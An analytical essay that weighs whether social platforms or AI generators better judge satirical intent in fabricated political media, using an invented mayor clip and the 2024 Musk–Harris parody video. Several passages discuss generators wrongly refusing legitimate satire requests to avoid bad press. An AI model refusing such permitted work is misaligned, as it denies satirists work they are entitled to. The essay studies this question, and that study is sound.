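# Whether platforms can judge satirical intent better than AI generators

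## What it means to judge satirical intent

Satirical intent is the purpose of mocking or criticising someone, rather than deceiving an audience, with an invented speech, image or recording. Two kinds of service now have to judge it. A generator is an AI model, with the service around it, that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A platform, such as X, YouTube or Facebook, hosts posts and spreads them to an audience. Either may have to decide whether a fabricated video of a politician is a joke. Some people would leave that decision to platforms, arguing that platforms have context and AI models do not. Context here means information outside the item itself: its author, caption, stated purpose, audience and replies.

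### Satire and parody

Scholars do not agree on a definition of satire, and many have given up on finding one. They instead use a cluster account, which lists typical features such as moral criticism, ridicule, irony and amusement. A satire will have some of these features but needs no particular one. Declercq (2018), in *A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)*, objects that this account is too broad. Picasso's *Guernica* has moral criticism, absurdity, grotesquery and exaggeration, yet people do not commonly call it satire. Declercq defines satire by its purpose, which is both to critique and to entertain. The two aims interact, and neither is purely a means to the other. By critique he means committed moral opposition to a target, backed by some analysis of what is socially wrong with it. The opposition need not be decent or correct, so Declercq counts *Die Brennessel*, a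 Nazi magazine, as satire.

The choice between these accounts affects what a judge must examine. On a cluster account, much of the evidence, such as exaggeration and absurdity, is visible in the item itself. On Declercq's, the judge has to work out the item's purpose, which may be hard to tell from the item alone. His definition also excludes comedy that only aims for a laugh. He argues that the BBC panel show *Mock the Week*, whose panellists riffed on the name of the football official Sepp Blatter, is not satire, however it is marketed. That distinction may be useful in criticism, but it matters little in a rule against deception, since a silly clip with no moral point is no more a lie than a pointed one. The looser everyday sense of "satire", which Declercq resists, fits disputes over fabricated media better.

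Parody is imitation, usually mocking, of a recognisable work, style or person. It is a method, whereas satire is a purpose, so the two only partly overlap. An affectionate impression of a president can be parody without any critique, while a fake campaign advert that ridicules the candidate is both parody and satire. Parody causes most of the trouble with AI-made media because forgers also want a close imitation.

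An item is not necessarily satire because its maker calls it that. Declercq describes the label as a fig leaf for malicious humour, citing a Channel 4 spokesperson who defended a comedian's jokes about a disabled child as satirical comment. A self-declared label, meaning a mark such as "parody" that the maker or poster puts on an item, is stronger evidence of what that person wants others to think the item is than of what the item is for.

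### One clip and three questions

Suppose a comedian who is angry about her city's roads uses an AI generator to make a twenty-second video of the mayor announcing, in his own voice, that the city will stop filling potholes and register them as wetlands. She posts it on her comedy channel with "parody" in the caption, and her followers laugh. Two days later, a volunteer for the mayor's opponent downloads the video and posts it with a new caption, "He finally admits it". A resident believes that post and shares the video with his neighbours as a warning.

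The file is identical in all three posts. The maker's intent is what the person who created the item meant by it. Here it was to mock, and nothing that happens later changes that. The sharer's intent is what a person who reposts the item means by doing so. The volunteer meant to deceive, while the resident sincerely meant to inform people but was mistaken. Viewers' understanding is whether the people who see the item take it as a joke or as a real record, and it probably varies within each audience. A few of the comedian's own followers may have believed the clip, and some of the volunteer's readers will have recognised a joke about wetlands.

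The opposite mismatch can also occur, as when someone fakes a recording in earnest to damage the mayor and a blogger reposts it to laugh at how bad it is.

Whether a file is satire has no single answer, because the maker's intent, the sharer's intent and viewers' understanding can all differ. The maker's intent is the same wherever the file appears, assuming one maker with one purpose. The sharer's intent can change from post to post, and the proportion of viewers who understand the file as satire changes with the audience. Researchers can measure understanding by asking viewers what they thought they saw, but intent is a state of mind that a judge has to infer from words, conduct and circumstances.

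### Two decisions and two errors

An AI generator has to decide whether to fulfil a user's request before anyone has posted or seen the item. The service can try to infer what the user means from the request and any reason given, but it can only predict what the person sharing the item will intend and how viewers will understand it.

The platform decides after someone has posted the item. It can leave the item up or remove it, but it can also label it or limit its spread. It has to decide again with every repost, and the person posting the item may not know who made it or why.

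Either decision can go wrong in two ways. Wrongful restriction means refusing, removing or penalising real satire as if it were deception. Missed deception means letting a deceptive item through as if it were satire. For a judge of a given skill, treating doubtful cases more strictly leads to more wrongful restriction and less missed deception.

How often each error occurs also depends on how common deception is. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 fabricated clips of politicians are deceptive, the rest are jokes, and a judge gets nine in ten of each kind right. The judge catches 18 of the 20 deceptive clips but also restricts 98 of the 980 jokes, more than five for every deception caught. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds wherever deceptive items are a small minority. A test with equal numbers of jokes and deceptions will not show it.

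The same decision can also be an error by one standard and correct by another. Suppose the platform removes the comedian's original post because a third of its viewers believed it. That is wrongful restriction if the standard is the maker's intent, but it may be the right call if the standard is viewers' understanding. If the platform leaves the volunteer's repost up because the clip began as a joke, it respects the maker's intent but misses the sharer's deception. Any claim that platforms or models are good at recognising satire relies on one of these standards, even if that standard is unstated.

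### Poe's law

Poe's law, the best-known statement of the difficulty, holds that without a clear sign of intent, some readers will take a parody of an extreme view as sincere. It comes from an August 2005 argument about creationism on christianforums.com. After one member remarked that people might have taken another's post seriously without its winking emoticon, Nathan Poe replied that, without a smiley or some equally obvious sign of humour, it was "utterly impossible to parody a Creationist in such a way that someone won't mistake" the parody for the real thing. A guide to manners on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, had already warned in 1983 that readers would take unmarked satire seriously however obvious it seemed to its author.

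Poe's sentence turns on the word "someone". It predicts that at least one reader will be wrong. People often draw a much stronger conclusion from it, that nobody can tell parody from sincerity online. The philosopher Scott Aikin pulled these claims apart. Aikin (2012), in *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse*, distinguishes three versions:

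- Some readers will consistently mistake parodies of religious extremism for sincere statements.
- For any web page that parodies religious extremism, at least one sincere page is equally extreme.
- If a parody page has no overt cues, nothing in its content can distinguish it from a sincere page.

His example for the first version is LandoverBaptist.com, a spoof of an American fundamentalist church. Most of the letters on the site scold its creators for misreading the Bible and show no sign that the writers noticed the joke. Aikin points out that the joke is not especially hard to notice, because the site links to a shop that sells atheist T-shirts. He also suspects that the owners publish only the letters from people they have fooled. The letters therefore support the modest claim but provide almost no evidence of how many visitors are fooled. Aikin treats this version as close to a truism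 about irony of any kind.

Pairs of similar statements, one a parody and the other sincere, support the second version. Landover's fictional pastor dismisses global warming because God is going to burn the planet anyway. John Shimkus, a real member of the US House of Representatives, denied global warming because of a passage in Genesis. If every parody has a sincere counterpart like that, a statement's extremity alone doesn't show that it is a joke, and the third version follows for readers who have only the page's content to go on. Aikin aims to spell out what people commit themselves to when they cite the law, without arguing that either version is true.

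The third version is still weaker than "nobody can tell". It applies only where overt cues are missing, and it covers only what anyone can learn from the content. A reader who knows who runs the site, or what else they have published, has evidence that the claim doesn't cover. If anything, the third version is a reason to look for context, though it doesn't guarantee that the context will be available or that whoever has it will use it well.

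Aikin also observes that listeners assume a speaker is sincere unless something marks the speech as sarcastic. This matters for reposts because the channel gives the comedian's followers a reason to drop that assumption before the clip starts, while the volunteer's readers have no such reason.

Applying all this to fabricated video requires some caution. Poe and Aikin were concerned with opinions, where the question is whether the writer believes what they wrote. The mayor clip depicts an event, and a journalist can find out whether it took place. That check will show that the clip is fabricated, which the comedian never denied, but it won't show whether she or the volunteer presented it as real footage.

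### Why a joke reaches the wrong people

Poe's law does not explain how a joke reaches unprepared readers. One way this happens is context collapse, in which separate audiences merge and a message reaches people who lack the background its author assumed. danah boyd, who studies social media, wrote about "collapsed contexts" in a 2002 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and took much of the idea from Joshua Meyrowitz's work on television. One of Meyrowitz's examples is the Black Power advocate Stokely Carmichael, who spoke in one style to black audiences and in another to white ones. He could not use both styles on broadcast television, so he spoke as he did to black audiences and alienated white viewers.

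Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, applied the idea to Twitter, which they argue flattens many audiences into one. They asked users whom they imagined reading their posts, and received 226 responses from 181 people. Many described friends, fans or someone much like themselves; one pictured "a fellow nerd". The researchers acknowledge that the sample was not representative, and they were studying how people present themselves, not satire. But an unmarked joke can be misread because of the gap they describe between the audience a writer imagines and the people who read the post. They also noted that reposting carries messages to new audiences, often in altered form, and that reposts may lose any reference to the original.

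In later work boyd listed the properties of online content that make this likely, which The Society Pages' *context collapse a literature review* (2013) summarises: the content is persistent, replicable, scalable and searchable. The mayor clip can therefore resurface in the week of an election, long after the row about potholes has died down. A copy works as well as the original and can reach a far larger audience, and a stranger who has never heard of the comedian can find it by searching for the mayor's name.

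Speakers have a safeguard against this when they talk face to face. Under what the psychologist Roger Kreuz called the principle of inferability, speakers use sarcasm only when they can be sure that the audience will understand it. *The use of verbal irony* (Kreuz, 2018), a chapter that first appeared in 1996, treats irony as constrained by the setting and by the relationship between the people involved. Kreuz's surveys found that people are more likely to use sarcasm with those they know well. In the experiments in *Asymmetries in the Use of Verbal Irony* (Kreuz and Link, 2002), participants read ironic remarks faster, and rated them as more ironic, when the remarks were addressed to someone who shared more common ground with the speaker. For *Social and paralinguistic cues to sarcasm*, Caucci and Kreuz (2012) filmed pairs of people in tasks designed to draw out sarcasm and found that friends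 signalled it with movements of the head, eyes and mouth more often than strangers did.

Common ground helps because irony usually depends on the listener noticing that something is wrong. *On Irony & Negation* (Giora, 1995) describes an older account in which the listener first sees that the literal meaning is unacceptable and then looks for another one. To find the wetlands announcement unacceptable, a viewer needs some idea of what the mayor might plausibly say. Local people have that, but someone three states away who already thinks city governments are run by fools may not.

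The principle of inferability covers the audience the speaker has in mind. The comedian satisfies it completely if her followers all get the joke, but she can still mislead thousands of people she never thought about. A missing label is therefore weak evidence of an intent to deceive, since a maker who expects to be understood has little reason to add one. Her confidence also doesn't show how strangers will interpret the clip.

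People who expect strangers to read their sarcasm seem to compensate by labeling it. Bamman and Smith (2015), in *Contextualized Sarcasm Detection on Twitter*, examined 9,767 replies that their writers had tagged #sarcasm or #sarcastic, alongside an equal number of tweets from users who had not used those tags. The tagged replies tended to go to people who had no history of mutual mentions with the writer, lived in other time zones, or had large followings. Bamman and Smith conclude that the tag helps strangers recognize sarcasm that friends would recognize through familiarity. This is plausible and fits Kreuz's principle, but their data cannot fully establish it because they compared tagged sarcasm with ordinary tweets and had no sample of the untagged sarcasm that friends presumably exchange.

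A tag or caption keeps strangers from being misled only while it stays attached to the video. Parody videos have lost theirs when reposted, including an altered Kamala Harris campaign video in July 2024, and the volunteer in the invented case only had to leave out one word. Cues inside the clip, such as a spoken disclaimer or a line too absurd for any mayor to say, are harder to lose because a sharer has to edit the video to remove them. But the absurd line works only if viewers know enough to find it absurd.

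## The argument that platforms have the context models lack

The case for leaving satire to platforms borrows from a wider argument, mainly about the misuse of AI. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe by looking at the model alone, because safety depends largely on where and how people use it. Their essay does not discuss satire, and extending the argument to satire takes further steps that are less secure than the original.

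### Phishing, disinformation and jokes

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email is ordinary. It might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as an honest colleague's email might. The harm is in the attachment or the web page, which the model doesn't have access to. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails, including legitimate marketing.

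Disinformation raises a similar problem. Even if a developer could build a model that refused every request for a false statement, a propagandist could still ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing himself. The refusals would hardly limit him. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

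In both examples the user decides what information the model receives. A fraudster has no reason to mention the fake login page. A more intelligent model would not solve this, because the missing facts are not in the request. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a developer who relies on refusals will let misuse through while also turning away innocent users "like an overzealous censor". They want the main defences placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. For disinformation, one of their suggestions is to detect and label bot accounts on social media.

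Other writers accept much of this premise. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that traditional safety engineering assesses a product in its context of use. Engineers judge a self-driving car, for example, against particular roads, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety, and they want people who work on it to exchange ideas with those who work "upstream", studying what a general-purpose model can do in any setting. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which favours regulating the most capable models, concedes that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that its developers cannot see while building it.

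The clip of the mayor turning potholes into wetlands fits the pattern. The volunteer could have typed the comedian's exact request, and the model could not have told them apart. His post was deceptive because of its caption, "He finally admits it", which he wrote outside the generator after the video was made. A fraudster similarly adds the harmful link to a finished email.

It is less clear that the defences carry over, because an email scanner can compare a link with a list of known bad addresses, but a platform has no such list for insincere jokes. Narayanan and Kapoor say where defences should go, but this doesn't establish that whoever works there can recognise a joke. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft, Rescorla (2026) argues that neither the prompt nor the content reliably reveals disinformation, because the objectionable part is that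 someone presents the content as true. He concludes that it is hard to stop people from either generating or spreading it. That seems too pessimistic about the volunteer's post, where the caption all but states that the footage is real. Rescorla's description would fit if the volunteer had posted the clip without a caption.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They originally included non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person shown has consented. A model can only refuse such images by refusing all intimate images, which they consider worthwhile. Rescorla notes that systems can refuse to depict recognisable people, so a generator could treat politicians in the same way. This rule would require no judgement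 of intent and would have stopped both the comedian and the volunteer. It would also stop anyone else from using that generator to make realistic joke videos of real politicians.

### O'Keefe's reply and later statements

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had made some important points and some incorrect ones. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He thinks deciding where each measure belongs takes skill, and he objects to blanket statements that rule out either approach.

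The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless. But they treat measures inside the model as exceptions to a rule, whereas O'Keefe would decide case by case.

For satire, the case-by-case approach looks better because users reveal much more about their intent in some requests than in others. A user who asks for a video of the mayor registering potholes as wetlands has revealed very little. Another might ask for the same video to look like leaked phone footage so that people will believe it before Tuesday's vote. That user has stated an intent to deceive, and a model can refuse the request without also refusing satirists. This approach catches only careless deceivers, and even they can rephrase the request, but it hinders satirists little and doesn't depend on what a platform does later.

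Narayanan and Kapoor have since granted part of this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they say that training models to refuse can make misuse harder for casual attackers. They also soften the claim about context, saying that the model "often" lacks it. They accept that a model with extensive access to a user's personal information could judge intent better. But they oppose giving it that access because it would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and would create a new way for personal data to leak.

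*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a narrower way to give the generator context. It starts from the same observation, that a query can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, and suggests giving dual-use outputs only to verified users. The proposal is high-level and covers dual-use requests in general. It would suit satire badly. Verification can establish that someone works for a comedy programme, but many satirists are amateurs with no credentials to verify, and a verified comedian's clip is as easy to repost as anyone else's.

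Another option is to put defences in several places. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) combines training models to refuse harmful requests with strengthening society's defences, which is close to what O'Keefe recommends. It addresses severe harms, so it supports the general design but offers little guidance on jokes.

The same goes for the latest statement from Kapoor and Narayanan, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), which deals mostly with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They object to restrictions on the companies building a tool when other people do the harm, and they prefer defences spread across society to a single chokepoint. That preference complicates any use of their work to argue for leaving satire to platforms, because platforms would also be a chokepoint if they alone decided what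 counts as a joke.

### Who can see which signal

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument is about models, but the comedian deals with a company that runs one. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) distinguishes a model from a system, which is a product in its deployment setting, including monitoring tools, engineering staff and users. A generator in this wider sense can have information that the model lacks when answering a request.

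Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this themselves when they say that reviewing an account's history is far easier than judging a single query, because the account may have made hundreds of queries. The reviewer may also be able to point to an attack that has already taken place, such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's output. They present this as an advantage of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, no company can review their queries.

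"Context" therefore covers several signals, and generators and platforms do not have access to the same ones. The table below assumes that separate companies run the generator and the platform, and that the maker used a hosted model.

| Signal | Can the generator see it? | Can the platform see it? | What it mostly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Yes, if the user gives one | Only if the poster repeats it | Maker's intent |
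| Prompt history | Yes, for that account, if the service keeps it | No | Maker's intent |
| Drafts | Yes, those made with that generator | No, only the version someone posts | Maker's intent |
| Author's past posts | Only if the user supplies them or the service looks them up | Yes, if the author has an account there | Maker's intent, or the sharer's if the poster is someone else |
| Caption | No, unless the user asks for help writing it | Yes, for each post | Sharer's intent, and the maker's on the original post |
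| Audience | Only what the user says about it | Yes, at least who follows the account and who saw the post | Viewers' understanding |
| Replies | No | Yes, once people have replied | Viewers' understanding |
| Spread | No | Yes, within its own service | How many people a mistake would affect |

The claim that platforms have context that models lack is roughly right about the sharer's intent and viewers' understanding. It is much weaker for the maker's intent, because some of the best evidence is available only to the generator. Suppose a user asks for the mayor's wetlands announcement, then for a version without the wetlands, and finally for a shaky picture and muffled sound. That sequence suggests the user is removing the joke and making the clip more believable, but the platform receives only the last version. The sequence is not proof, because the comedian might have asked for the shaky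 picture herself, but it is better evidence of purpose than anything in the finished file.

A purpose stated in a prompt is weaker evidence of satirical intent, since a deceiver can type "for a comedy sketch" as easily as a comedian can. Platforms have the same problem when a caption includes the word "parody".

What belongs in each column can also change. Rescorla describes AI agents that operate a user's web browser as if the user were at the keyboard. An agent that made the mayor clip and then posted it for the user would see the caption and the account as well as the drafts, but not who reposted the clip two days later.

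### Having a signal, using it in time and wanting to act on it

A "yes" in the table means only that the signal reaches a company's systems, and some signals arrive damaged. Rescorla reports that social media sites and messaging apps frequently process files in ways that invalidate C2PA records, which are signed records of a file's origin and later edits, so a platform can lose evidence that came with the upload. He also notes that most platforms make no real attempt to verify who their users are. An "author's past posts" are therefore an account's past posts, and a volunteer who opens a new account for the occasion has none.

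Other signals, such as replies and data on how a clip spreads, arrive too late to help the platform judge the clip at upload. At that point, the platform can read the caption, look at the account's earlier posts and estimate who will see the clip. A reply such as "this is from a comedy channel" may be the best evidence the platform gets, but some viewers will already have believed the clip, and the platform still has to find that reply among the others and decide whether to trust it. Experiments are needed to measure how much such signals improve judgments of satirical intent, even when they arrive in time.

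Reviewing an account's history has the same limit. Narayanan and Kapoor say that real-time assessment by AI can't match patient human analysis, which is plausible, but a fake released on the eve of an election leaves little time for such analysis. A reviewer who reads the volunteer's history a week later can close his account and may deter the next person, but people will already have voted.

A company may also have the signal in time and not want to act on it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known advocates of downstream defences, write that social media companies have arguably underemphasised safety in the algorithms that choose what users see, and that competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations. They blame this partly on how hard it is to attribute a social harm to a particular product. A platform can dispute for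 years whether its feed did any damage, whereas a car maker suffers as soon as its product fails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore do not assume that downstream companies will provide the defences they advocate, and how platforms handle satire in practice needs separate evidence.

Developers of AI generators have their own incentives, which probably favour refusal. In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer whose model produces dangerous material can change the model's behaviour and avoid bad press. A convincing fake of the mayor could end up in the news with the generator's name attached, while a comedian who gets a refusal will usually just be annoyed. If developers respond to that difference, they will wrongly refuse many requests to avoid missing a few deceptive ones, though their practice may differ.

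Bringing the two services together does not solve the problem of motive. Rescorla recounts what happened after X integrated Grok, an AI system whose image tool did not effectively restrict explicit pictures. Users asked it on a large scale to make explicit versions of ordinary photographs posted on X, and the results appeared on X too. The integrated service handled the requests, the source photographs and the finished images, but having more of the context in one place did not prevent the misuse. Explicit images are a different problem from satire and arguably an easier one, since software can detect nudity.

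### What a missing caption is worth

The caption is the platform's most direct signal to viewers that a clip is a joke. An example with invented numbers shows how much a caption can reveal and how quickly copying destroys its value. Suppose there are 1,000 altered clips of politicians, half meant as satire and half meant to deceive. Parody captions appear on 80% of the satirical clips and 20% of the deceptive ones, because some deceivers like to have an excuse ready.

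Honest makers probably caption their work more often than dishonest ones. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, to limit legal and reputational risks. Admitting to using AI is different from admitting that something is a joke, but parodists face similar risks.

On the original posts, 400 satirical clips and 100 deceptive ones have the caption, so a judge who sees it can put the probability of satire at 400 in 500, or 80%. Without the caption, the probability is 100 in 500, or 20%. The judge would have said 50% before looking, so both the presence and the absence of the caption are informative.

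Suppose people download and repost all 1,000 clips, and 90% of the captions disappear, regardless of what the clip was for.

| Clips | Satirical | Deceptive | Probability of satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals with a caption | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Originals without a caption | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Copies with a caption | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Copies without a caption | 460 | 490 | 48% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, which weighs how often each kind of clip would lack a caption. After copying, 92% of satirical clips have none (1 − 0.8 × 0.1), and neither do 98% of deceptive clips (1 − 0.2 × 0.1). The probability that an uncaptioned copy is satire is then

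(0.92 × 0.5) ÷ (0.92 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.48.

A missing caption used to lower the judge's estimate of satirical intent from 50% to 20%. Now it lowers the estimate only to 48%, so it provides almost no information. A surviving caption is as informative as before, but only 50 of the 1,000 copies still have one.

Suppose a platform does not notice the change, and leaves captioned clips up and removes the rest. On the originals, it gets 800 of the 1,000 right, with 100 wrongful restrictions and 100 missed deceptions. On the copies, it gets 530 right, barely better than chance, and 460 of its 470 mistakes are wrongful restrictions.

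These results depend on the assumption that half the clips are satire. One real count is close to that. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's collection of AI use in the 2024 elections and judged that half involved no deceptive intent. But "not deceptive" covers more than satire, and the cases a magazine collects are probably not typical of what people post. If only 20 clips in 1,000 were deceptive, as in the earlier example of the two errors, an uncaptioned original would be satire about 92% of the time.

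Another assumption in the example is that captions are lost regardless of the sharer's intent. In practice, sharers who want to deceive have a reason to remove the caption, while those who just find the clip funny may lose it by accident. If a platform could tell that someone had deliberately cut the word "parody", it would learn something about that sharer but nothing against the maker, who put the word there.

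A platform may be able to recover some of the context lost when a post is copied. Rescorla describes how services detect known images of child abuse by comparing uploads with a database of perceptual hashes, which are compact fingerprints of those images. In principle, a platform could use similar matching to trace the volunteer's post back to the comedian's channel, which still has the caption. This would work only if the platform had the original or its fingerprint and could make the match before many people had seen the copy. The platform would then know that the clip began as a joke, but it would still have to decide what to do about a man who had posted it as a confession.

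## Parody videos that lost their labels when reposted

In July 2024 a YouTuber posted a fake Kamala Harris campaign advert and labelled it a parody. Elon Musk, the owner of X, reposted the video on the platform without the label.

### The altered Harris advert

Harris's campaign released its first advert, "We Choose Freedom", on 25 July, when she was US vice president and the likely Democratic candidate for president. The next morning Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator who posts as Mr Reagan, uploaded his own version to X and YouTube. He kept much of the footage and the "Harris for President" branding, but replaced the narration with an AI clone of Harris's voice. He also cut the images of Donald Trump and his running mate JD Vance and added images of President Joe Biden. The fake Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire", says Biden is senile and admits she doesn't know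 "the first thing about running the country".

Kohls titled the video "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), issued in his later lawsuit against a California law on election deepfakes. ABC10 (2024) reported that YouTube also displayed a notice that the video was altered or synthetic.

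Musk posted the video about eight hours after Kohls did. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Elon Musk shares manipulated Harris video, in seeming violation of X’s policies* (2024), a reprinted *New York Times* report, says that he wrote only "This is amazing", followed by a laughing emoji. The clip had no disclaimer, so the emoji was his followers' only sign that it was a joke. Musk evidently made a new post instead of using X's repost button, which would have shown Kohls's title with the video. News reports nonetheless call it a repost. Neither the *Times* report nor ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, an Associated Press story, says whether his copy linked to the original in some other way.

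The post had 98 million views by 28 July, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Shared Misleading AI Video of Vice President Kamala Harris on X* (2024) gave 128.9 million a day later, and Axios' *Deepfakes' parody loophole* (2024) gave about 130 million on 30 July. In August, when the post was still up, Mother Jones put the figure at more than 134 million. These are X's own counts of views, not people. About 96% of the August total had built up within three days, so a correction would have had little time. The clip also spread far beyond its intended audience. Kohls had roughly 80,000 followers on X, and Musk's copy received more than 1,600 views for each of them.

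Some users tried to add a correction through Community Notes, the X feature in which volunteers propose notes on misleading posts and rate each other's proposals. Several proposed labelling Musk's post as manipulated over the weekend, ABC News reports, but no note had appeared by 30 July. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, called the proposed notes "a partisan food fight". X shows a note only when raters reach a consensus, and CCDH (2024), a campaign group critical of X, argues that this keeps notes off posts about polarising issues.

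In its *Letter to Elon Musk and X*, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the company to remove or robustly label both posts, including the one Kohls had already called a parody.

By late Sunday, 28 July, Musk had pinned Kohls's original post to his profile. This let visitors to the profile see where the video came from, but it didn't help people who came across his unlabelled copy in their feeds. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had written that manipulating a voice in an advert like this should be illegal. Musk replied that a "renowned world authority", whose name was a crude pun, had told him that "parody is legal in America", as The Hill's *Elon Musk takes fire for posting fake video of Kamala Harris* reports.

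### X's rule and its exception for satire

Several critics said that Musk had broken X's rules. X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), the rule in force at the time, prohibited altered or out-of-context media that "may deceive or confuse people and lead to harm". Before X would label or remove a post, the post had to meet two conditions:

- Someone had deceptively altered or fabricated the media, or had shared it deceptively or with false context.
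- The media was likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm.

The rule exempted memes and satire, provided they did not cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media".

This wording covered all three things a judge of satire might assess. Deceptive alteration mostly concerns the maker, deceptive sharing concerns the sharer, and confusion concerns viewers' understanding. Because the exception depended on confusion, Kohls's label could not determine whether it applied. A sincere satirist would lose the exception if the joke misled enough people.

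Musk's caption, "This is amazing" with a laughing emoji, was a weak basis for a complaint under the sharing condition. X said it would not act against media shared with commentary or opinion that made no misleading claim about what the media was. The case against his post therefore rested on the altered voice and on how many people the post confused. X listed the AI fabrication of a real person among the factors it considered, but it didn't say how much confusion counted as "significant" or how it would measure confusion.

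X has since rewritten the rule and dropped its separate exception for satirical media. X's *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits manipulated media "shared as authentic" when it can cause widespread confusion or serious harm, but lets people share such media "in non-deceptive ways". X told California's attorney general that it had merged its older rules on authenticity without removing or changing any policy language, but the differences between the two texts seem to contradict this. The new wording puts more weight on how the sharer presents an item. That probably makes a post like Musk's easier to defend, because he never claimed that the advert was real.

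### Disagreement over whether the joke was obvious

Kohls maintained that the video was obviously a parody, with or without a label. According to The Decoder, he also thought Musk had not imagined that anyone could mistake it for a real advert. Kohls had an interest in saying so, but some of Musk's critics agreed with him. An otherwise scathing Gizmodo piece about Musk argued that even his most credulous fans couldn't have believed Harris said these things. In Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election*, Casey Newton found it "fairly self-evident" that the clip was a parody.

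Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told the Associated Press that most people would believe the video was real because its quality was good enough and its script fed on things people were already saying about Harris. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, expected most people not to believe the voice was hers. He was still concerned because he thought hearing the words in her voice made the video more powerful. A parody label would not address Farid's concern, which would remain even if every viewer got the joke.

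All of these people were predicting how others would react, and none had surveyed viewers. The closest thing to direct evidence is ABC10's report that some commenters asked whether the video was real or made with AI. These comments show uncertainty, but they are a poor measure of belief, because someone who was sure the video was real would have no reason to ask.

Newton's reading seems right if we consider only the script. Even viewers who know little about politics would realize that candidates don't call themselves incompetent in their own adverts. But people scroll past videos after a few seconds, and some of Musk's followers may have thought so badly of Harris that the script sounded only slightly exaggerated. If even one view in a hundred left someone believing the clip, that would be 1.3 million views. X's rule didn't specify whether "significant confusion" meant a share of the audience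 or a total, so it is unclear whether this would count.

Newton also grouped the Harris video with a false story about Vance and a couch, writing that "no one who is sharing them would mind if people believed them." He compared both to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that aims to persuade without regard for the truth. Unlike the volunteer or the resident in the pothole example, Newton's sharer is happy for some people to laugh and others to believe. A platform that asks such a person whether the post is a joke or a deception may get a truthful answer that doesn't help. Newton was inferring this attitude, though, and had no special evidence of what Musk was thinking.

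### Information, process or willingness

X had nearly every signal a platform can have, including Kohls's post and title, his earlier posts, Musk's caption, the replies, the view count and the proposed notes. It lacked any prompts and drafts, but these could hardly have made Kohls's stated purpose clearer than a title with "PARODY" in capitals. X had all the evidence it needed about Kohls eight hours before Musk posted.

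Information about viewers was harder to get. X could see their replies, but its exception for satire depended on what they believed. It could have asked a sample of viewers what they thought the video was, but nothing in the contemporary reports suggests that it did. Part of the failure may therefore have been a lack of information that the company could have collected.

The process was also weak, because a system that requires consensus will struggle with any post about an election, even when the dispute is over a checkable fact. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim about a batch of ballots in Los Angeles that spread widely on X in June 2026. Dozens of people wrote corrections, but raters didn't reach consensus on any of them. Raters have even more to disagree about when the dispute is over whether a joke is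 deceptive.

A note could have left that dispute open and said only that the voice was synthetic and that Kohls had posted the video as a parody. Kohls would have agreed with both statements. The Associated Press says only that users suggested labelling the post as manipulated. People who enjoyed the joke had some reason to resist that word, so a plainer note might have done better.

X also didn't have to wait for volunteers, because its rule allowed the company to label a post, show a warning before people shared it or reduce its visibility. But any employee who did so would have been acting against a post by the company's owner, Musk, who had endorsed Trump earlier that month. Musk did not respond to requests for comment from the *New York Times* or the Associated Press.

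The evidence after Sunday most clearly suggests that the label stayed off because Musk was unwilling to add it. By then he had publicly said that the video was satire and had shown that he knew where it came from. He could have replaced his post with one that included Kohls's title, or added the title in a reply. Mother Jones found the post still up in August with its original caption. Musk may have thought that the joke was obvious and that X's exception covered it. But he still chose to leave out an undisputed fact about the video's origin, and better information about satirical intent would not have changed that choice.

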